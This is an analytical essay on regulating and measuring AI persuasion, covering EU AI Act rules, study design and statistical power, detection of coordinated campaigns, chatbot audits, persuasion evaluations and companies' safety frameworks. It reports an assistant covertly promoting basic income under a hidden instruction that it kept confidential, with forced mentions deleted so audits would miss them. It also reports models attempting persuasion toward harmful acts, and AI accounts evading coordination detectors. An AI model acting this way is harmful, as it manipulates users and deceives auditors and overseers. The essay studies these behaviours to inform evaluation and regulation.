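The European Union's AI Act relies mainly on the kind of disclosure that made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious from the context (Lexology, *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations*). The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems*, 2026). Amendments that took effect on 27 July gave companies more time to meet the rules for high-risk systems but did not delay this duty, according to the consultancy The DPO Centre.

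Providers must also put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated content. The law firm Faegre Drinker notes that systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, and that fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Organisations that use AI must label deepfakes and some kinds of published text. None of these rules requires a chatbot to disclose that it is trying to persuade someone. A separate EU regulation requires political advertisements to name their sponsor and explain any targeting, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that it does not cover chatbots.

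Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, goes further by banning AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A one-sided message about a sales tax would probably fall well short of that. The forty emails are more deceptive, but a lawyer would still have to show that losing a vote on a shopping street is a significant harm. The labelling duty for published text may not cover private letters to a councillor.

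## How to measure such influence

One way to establish that the AI Act's ban applies to a manipulative AI system is to show that the system materially distorted people's behaviour. Most persuasion studies could not provide that evidence, because they record what people say they think a few minutes after a message or conversation. A study's results depend heavily on what researchers measure, when they measure it and whom they count.

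### Attitudes, beliefs, behaviour and ratings

An attitude is a judgement for or against something, such as a sales tax, while a belief concerns what is true, such as how much of the tax money would go to roads. Behaviour is what a person does, such as voting, and rated persuasiveness is a reader's opinion of the message itself. A message can change one of these without changing the others. A retired nurse might learn from a chatbot that most of the money is for roads, still support the tax, and then forget to vote.

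An advantage of measuring beliefs is that researchers can check whether a change was for the better. In randomised trials with 2,858 people, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) found that talking to a chatbot strengthened true beliefs and weakened false ones about as much as searching the internet did (*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*). Search is a sensible comparison because many people would use a search engine if they didn't ask a chatbot.

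Meta-analyses often average studies that measure different outcomes. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* pooled twelve comparisons of AI and human persuaders. Only one measured behaviour and one measured intentions. The other ten were classed as measuring attitudes, but two of them used ratings of how effective a message seemed. The meta-analysis warns that such ratings may overstate persuasion, because people give answers they think are acceptable or imagine a situation they aren't in.

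The scoring method also affects how persuasive a model appears. Chen and colleagues asked about policies on a five-point scale, then counted any support as 1 and everything else as 0. On this yes-or-no measure, a move from strong opposition to neutrality leaves a person's score unchanged, while a move from neutrality to mild support raises it from 0 to 1. On the minimum wage, Grok 4 was the least persuasive of four models on the five-point scale, but it beat GPT-4.1 on the yes-or-no measure by 12.7 points to 11.7. That gap could easily be due to chance, but it would change a published ranking.

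Splitting a scale in two also discards information. In the eight-week stealth experiment, the effect was 1.9 times its standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) on the full scale, but 0.7 times on the yes-or-no version. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that they did not specify the split in their advance plan. Researchers who choose the split after seeing the data can pick the one that suits them, even unintentionally.

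An average also doesn't show whose beliefs changed or by how much. Costello and colleagues found that chatbots could raise and lower belief in conspiracy theories by similar average amounts, but very large changes were more common when the chatbot argued against the theory. A developer worried about a few people changing their whole outlook would want to see how the changes were distributed.

A chatbot's measured advantage can also depend heavily on the benchmark. Chen and colleagues had to take the effect of their minimum-wage video from an earlier study, because a technical fault had replaced the video with a blank page. Their reweighting cut that effect from 9.7 points to 5.9, even though the two groups of participants had differed only slightly on each characteristic. The chatbots' effect of 13.6 points is 2.3 times the reweighted figure but only 1.4 times the original.

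### When to measure, and whom to count

Researchers can survey people straight after a conversation to see whether it changed their minds, but they need a later survey to see whether the change lasted. The later survey is harder to trust because some people don't come back. If those who changed their minds are more likely to return, the lasting effect will look too large. In the stealth experiment, 81 per cent of each group answered the final survey, so dropout probably does not explain the result.

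Researchers tend to look for lasting effects where they have already found large immediate ones. Velez and colleagues cancelled their second survey because the effect in the first was so small. This is a reasonable way to save money, but if it is common, the literature will contain few estimates of how long weak influence lasts.

A regulator who wants to know what an operator's hidden instruction did to its users would use the effect on everyone assigned to the treatment, while a psychologist who wants to know how strong the message was would use the effect on only those it reached. In the stealth experiment, the effect was 0.034 standard deviations for everyone assigned and 0.068 for those reached.

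Getting from one to the other requires assuming that the instruction influenced people only through the kind of exposure the researchers counted, and that it didn't prevent anyone's exposure. Velez and colleagues counted people as reached if the assistant had argued its assigned side at least once. The instruction raised that share by 51 percentage points. But 60 per cent of the group saw some mention of basic income, including hedged ones. If the hedged mentions also moved people, the calculation wrongly attributes their effect to the arguments, and dividing by 0.60 instead of 0.51 would give 0.057. Either way, dividing doesn't strengthen the evidence, because it enlarges the standard error along with the estimate.

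### Three arms for tailoring

An experiment on tailoring needs a generic message, a correctly tailored one and a wrongly tailored one, with people randomly assigned among them. A fourth group that gets no message shows whether any of them persuades. The table uses invented effects, in points of support:

| Generic | Correctly tailored | Wrongly tailored | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 4 | Fit with the reader matters, and good data is worth having |
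| 6 | 8 | 8 | Tailored messages are better for some reason other than fit |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | Bad data does harm, and good data only avoids it |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | Tailoring makes no difference |

Without the wrongly tailored arm, the first two rows look identical. Without the generic arm, the third row looks like a success for tailoring.

Researchers have to judge how much the wrong profile should differ from the participant's own. A reversed profile makes any penalty easy to detect, but it differs more than most real errors would. Another participant's profile, drawn at random, is closer to a real error such as a mailing list mix-up.

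The arms should differ only in the profile. Wei and colleagues, who fed heart rate and pupil size readings to a chatbot, found useful evidence on this in a preliminary test. Blinded judges saw signs of adaptation to emotion 99.6 per cent of the time when the model had both the readings and an instruction to use them, 15 per cent with the instruction alone, and 3 per cent with the readings alone. In the main experiment, however, the researchers switched the readings and the instruction on and off together.

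People's belief that a message is tailored may have an effect of its own. To help separate this from the effect of actual tailoring, Wei and colleagues included a condition in which participants knew the chatbot could sense them but it received no readings. Ratings were 1.42 points higher with real sensing than without it before participants knew about the sensing, and 0.33 points higher afterwards. The informed conversations always came last, though, so tiredness or practice could explain some of the change.

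### How many people a study needs

For two groups of equal size, the usual calculation is:

People per group = 15.7 × (1 − R²) ÷ d²

Here *d* is the true effect in standard deviations, and R² is the share of the variation in final answers that earlier answers explain. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the two-sided 5 per cent level. The 0.84 gives the study 80 per cent **power**, which is its chance of getting a significant result. The 2 accounts for chance error in both groups.

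Methods range from the stealth experiment to ordinary laboratory trials. Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg's *AI Trials Observatory* (November 2026) reviews randomised trials of how generative AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite it as finding that conspiracy beliefs fell by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials.

| Effect to detect | Standard deviations | People per group | If earlier answers explain 80% |
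|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the nine conspiracy trials | 0.45 | 78 | 16 |
| One overt conversation about basic income | 0.36 | 121 | 24 |
| Stealth mentions, if they reached everybody | 0.068 | 3,400 | 680 |
| Stealth mentions, everyone assigned | 0.034 | 13,600 | 2,700 |

A study more than large enough to detect the effect in the first row is far too small for the one in the last. The required sample grows with the square of the factor by which the average effect shrinks, so if an effect reaches only half the participants, the study needs four times as many people. Similarly, if an effect fades to 40 per cent of its original size after a month, detecting it then takes about six times as many people as on the first day.

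Asking people the same questions beforehand is very valuable because it makes small effects easier to detect. The standard error in the stealth experiment implies that earlier answers and the other background measures explained roughly 75 to 80 per cent of the variation in later answers. Even so, with 2,566 people in the final comparison, the experiment had slightly less than a 50 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of 0.034 at the two-sided 5 per cent level.

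Low power also distorts the results that reach statistical significance. If many teams ran that experiment and the true effect were 0.034, the significant estimates would overstate it by about 45 per cent on average. Journals that prefer significant results would then exaggerate the effect, even if every team had analysed its data correctly.

Yes-or-no outcomes require even larger samples. Detecting a 1-point change in support for a policy that half the public favours takes about 39,000 people per group if the study can't adjust for participants' earlier answers. A change that small might matter a lot to a campaign, but few researchers can afford a study large enough to detect it.

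Pooling trials is an easier way to get a large sample, if the trials are comparable. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* started with 112 separate records but could use only seven studies. About 76 per cent of the variation among its results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. No single feature, such as the model or the use of conversation, clearly explained those differences. A combination of features explained 82 per cent of them, but with only twelve estimates, a combination can fit well by chance.

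That search also ended in May 2025, before most of the models in recent experiments existed. The Observatory is a *living* review, which its authors plan to update as new trials appear. This suits a subject where the models change every few months. But a review can only summarise what has been measured, and an average of trials in which people agreed to talk about a conspiracy theory is little evidence of how often such conversations happen.

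### Measuring social pressure

A survey of the councillor's attitude to the street closure could miss most of the effect of the forty emails, because they might change her vote without changing her opinion.

Researchers could isolate the effect of false consensus by giving each official one of three inboxes. The first would hold a single email with all the arguments, the second forty emails with the same arguments, apparently from forty residents, and the third those same forty emails with a note that one company sent them all. Comparing officials' responses to the first two would measure the effect of numbers and repetition together, and comparing the last two would measure the effect of believing that the senders are independent.

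**Perceived majority opinion** is the most direct measure. Officials estimate what share of residents oppose the closure, with a reward for accuracy, and researchers compare the estimates with a proper survey of residents. If the councillor guesses 70 per cent and the survey finds 45, she is 25 points out. Officials may misjudge the public anyway, so researchers can isolate the effect of the emails only by comparing guesses between the randomly assigned inboxes. In the study of hostile Facebook comments, participants were paid for guesses of this kind, and the comments changed Democrats' guesses.

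Measuring **willingness to speak** requires comparing what people think privately with what they say publicly. Suppose 45 per cent of residents privately favour the closure, whether or not they see fake comments on the council's page. Without the fake comments, a third of those supporters post when invited. When the comments are there, only a fifth do. The fake comments have silenced people without persuading anybody. Inviting people to post is a better test than asking whether they would, because answering a hypothetical question carries no risk. The count must also include people who have stopped taking part. Schroeder and colleagues warn that by the time investigators have distinguished an AI harassment campaign from real criticism, its targets may have withdrawn from public life, so a survey of those still active would miss them.

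**The share of independent voices** describes the messages rather than the reader. If the councillor also has a dozen genuine letters, her 52 messages come from 13 sources, so the share is 25 per cent. Researchers know the number of sources in an experiment, but in a real inbox someone has to find it out. Counting sources is only a first step, since the formula for independent voices also discounts people who share the same mistakes.

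**The decision itself** matters most and is the hardest to study. To detect a change of 5 percentage points in how officials vote, an experiment would need about 1,600 officials in each group, all facing a similar choice. Faking consensus before a real vote would also be indefensible. Officials could judge realistic invented cases instead, though they may be braver when no voters are angry with them. Software maintainers are easier to study in one respect, because they make many similar decisions and often leave a public record of each.

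When participants can influence one another, as in the coordination game with AI agents, a study also needs many separate groups.

### Detecting coordination

Schroeder and colleagues explain that detectors generally look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent. Suppose two accounts each post ten times in a week, at random minutes. The chance that they post in the same minute five times is below one in a billion. If that happens, the accounts are not independent, but they may both belong to members of a union that sent five alerts, each prompting members to post.

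Genuine campaigns often come in bursts like this, so detectors wrongly flag real people. Schroeder and colleagues add that opponents can exploit such mistakes to discredit someone as a bot. Detectors are also becoming more likely to miss AI accounts, because these accounts can vary their language and posting times, and attackers can train them to copy the statistical pattern of a real movement.

Even a good detector will produce many false positives if covert campaigns are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 bursts of activity are covert campaigns and the rest are genuine. A detector that flags 80 per cent of the covert campaigns and 5 per cent of the genuine bursts will flag 80 covert campaigns and 495 genuine bursts, so only about 14 per cent of its flags will be correct. Flagged activity therefore needs further investigation before anyone concludes that it is covert.

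Schroeder and colleagues want continuous monitoring with public audits. They also suggest testing detectors against simulated swarms, since defenders can't observe how real ones make decisions. These tests should reveal weaknesses the designers thought of. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that platforms will do enough voluntarily, because fake accounts raise the engagement figures that bring in revenue.

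### Asking the named senders

An official can also write to the people whose names are on the messages, as the air district in Southern California did. This catches names used without permission, which analysing the wording would not reveal, but many people may not answer. Suppose a town contacts 100 named senders, and 30 confirm their messages, 10 deny sending them and 60 don't answer. A quarter of those who answered deny sending a message, but the share of all 100 who sent nothing could be anywhere from 10 to 70 per cent.

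Some answers will also be wrong. People forget that they clicked a button on a campaign's website, and someone whose letter has become controversial may deny sending it. A false sender who controls the email address will confirm having written the letter. The town should therefore choose senders at random, reach them by phone or post, and ask what they wrote about before showing them the message. A confirmed letter may still be part of an organised campaign, which people are entitled to join.

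### Auditing a chatbot over time

Velez and colleagues recommend repeated audits, but one changed answer between audits means little. The title of *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from the fact-checking charity Full Fact's chatbot benchmark, suggests that even accuracy can change overnight. An auditor needs many runs on each date to measure how much answers normally vary, and should know when the developer updated the model, because an update can change answers unintentionally.

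Audits can also miss real persuasion. The stealth assistant raised basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, so an auditor sending similar everyday prompts would need 87 of them for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once. When Velez and colleagues replayed opening messages from earlier conversations, an assistant given their final instruction raised the subject in 30 per cent of cases when arguing for basic income and 23 per cent when arguing against it. An auditor would need only 9 to 12 prompts like those for the same chance. The rate may have been higher because some of the earlier conversations were paid tasks about politics and economics. But to choose such prompts, an auditor has to guess what the operator wants to promote.

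The experiment suggests other ways an audit could miss such influence. The hidden instruction was part of the researchers' own platform, so testing the same two models directly would not have revealed it. In tests, the default model kept its instructions confidential when asked. Another model checked whether each mention sounded natural. If a mention in a closing paragraph seemed forced, the system deleted that paragraph before the user saw it.

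Auditors could check for an assistant that fits its argument to each user's views, as this one did, by running pairs of accounts that differ only in their stated opinions. They would then find it hard to tell manipulation from politeness, because ordinary chatbots also adapt to what users say about themselves.

### Tests by developers and institutes

Developers would like to know how persuasive a model is before releasing it. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, sort the existing tests into four kinds:

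| Kind of test | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised human trial | A model argues with a person, whose views or actions the researchers measure | Expensive, and unethical on dangerous topics |
| Unpersonalised human trial | One group of people supplies the prompts and another judges the arguments | Loses the effect of tailoring |
| AI judge | A model rates text meant for people | Often disagrees with human judgements |
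| Full simulation | One model tries to persuade another | A model may not react as a person would |

OpenAI's MakeMePay is a full simulation in which one model tries to get another to donate money. Such tests are quick and harm nobody, but a high score may only mean that the model playing the donor is easy to persuade.

Kowal and colleagues avoid part of this problem by measuring whether a model *tries* to persuade. Their Attempt to Persuade Eval covers 600 topics, from harmless opinions to incitement to mass murder. GPT-4o plays a user who strongly disagrees with a statement, and the model under test has instructions to change that user's mind. A third model judges whether each reply attempts to persuade. A full run takes 10 to 30 minutes.

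The test revealed a problem that ordinary safety tests had missed. GPT-4o refused all 100 direct requests for help with extremely harmful acts, but when told to persuade someone else to commit such acts, it tried in 59 cases.

The automatic judge's labels matched human labels 84 per cent of the time overall and 77 per cent on the most harmful topics, excluding easy refusals. GPT-4o's rate of persuasion attempts on those topics ranged from 56 to 74 per cent depending on the judge or simulated user, so small differences between models mean little. The judge could not reliably grade the strength of an attempt, so the test records only whether the model made one.

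Inspect Evals, the UK AI Security Institute's public collection of tests, includes *APE*, which uses GPT-4o as the default user and judge. Keeping the same judge makes results comparable from year to year, but an older judge may miss newer models' subtle attempts at persuasion.

In Kowal, Timm and colleagues' *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to persuade on fewer than 10 per cent of the most harmful topics, while Gemini 3 Pro did so on nearly all. All three models now have successors, so the results are most useful for showing how much test settings affect the measured rate. Gemini's rate was about 90 per cent with little reasoning before each reply and about 25 per cent with a lot. Cutting two sentences from the prompt, one of which described the exercise as research, brought the rate to 75 per cent.

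A low rate of attempts protects less than it appears to, because operators can ask repeatedly or retrain the model. If a model tried to persuade on 5 per cent of requests and each request were independent, an operator who asked 45 times would have a 90 per cent chance of at least one attempt. Kowal and colleagues retrained GPT-4o through OpenAI's own customisation service, and its refusals on the worst topics fell from between 9 and 39 per cent to 2 per cent or less. On ordinary politics there may be no refusals to remove, since every chatbot in Chen and colleagues' first experiment carried out its persuasion task.

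A model's willingness to manipulate people does not show whether it would succeed, so some developers also run human trials. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a design in which researchers record participants' attitudes, then randomly assign them to a non-AI baseline, a model with explicit steering or a model with non-explicit steering. Afterwards, they measure attitudes and behaviour and debrief everyone. They record both efficacy (how well manipulation works) and propensity (how often the model attempts it).

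Sample size is again a problem in human trials. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro was more inclined to manipulate than earlier models, but saw no evidence that the model was better at manipulating. Kowal and colleagues reply that the odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled on average, though the intervals were too wide to establish a difference. They think greater effectiveness is the most likely explanation. They may be right, but the trial was too small to be good evidence either way, so its result offers little reassurance.

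### Persuasion in companies' safety frameworks

Large AI companies publish frameworks setting out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as one of four risks. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, leaving it to the company's rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

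OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and EU rules, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. It sets three capability tiers for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, and it calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". OpenAI thinks monitoring models after release may suit this risk better than testing them beforehand.

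This argument is partly right, because no test before release can show how often persuasion will reach people. But monitoring covers only what happens on a company's own products, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) itself observes that threat activity rarely stays on one platform. Before release, a developer can at least test a model's willingness to attempt persuasion, which takes half an hour.

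In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework as a "critical capability level", a point at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards (Google DeepMind, 2025). According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the definition covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings.

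Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses early-warning tests to check whether a model has reached an alert threshold, which is set below the critical level. A model that crosses the threshold gets a closer assessment and a response plan. The plan may add safeguards, or raise the threshold if Google still considers the model far from the critical level. When deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, Google may also consider whether rival models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards. The 2026 version introduced lower "tracked" levels for some other risks but not for manipulation, so it has no level for influence that is real but small.

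Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 made no commitments on persuasion because the company judged that the capability was not yet well enough understood. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have published policies on what their models should refuse to write. Kowal and colleagues concluded that replies in their 2025 test clearly broke these policies, and they could do so without knowing whether the replies would have persuaded anyone.
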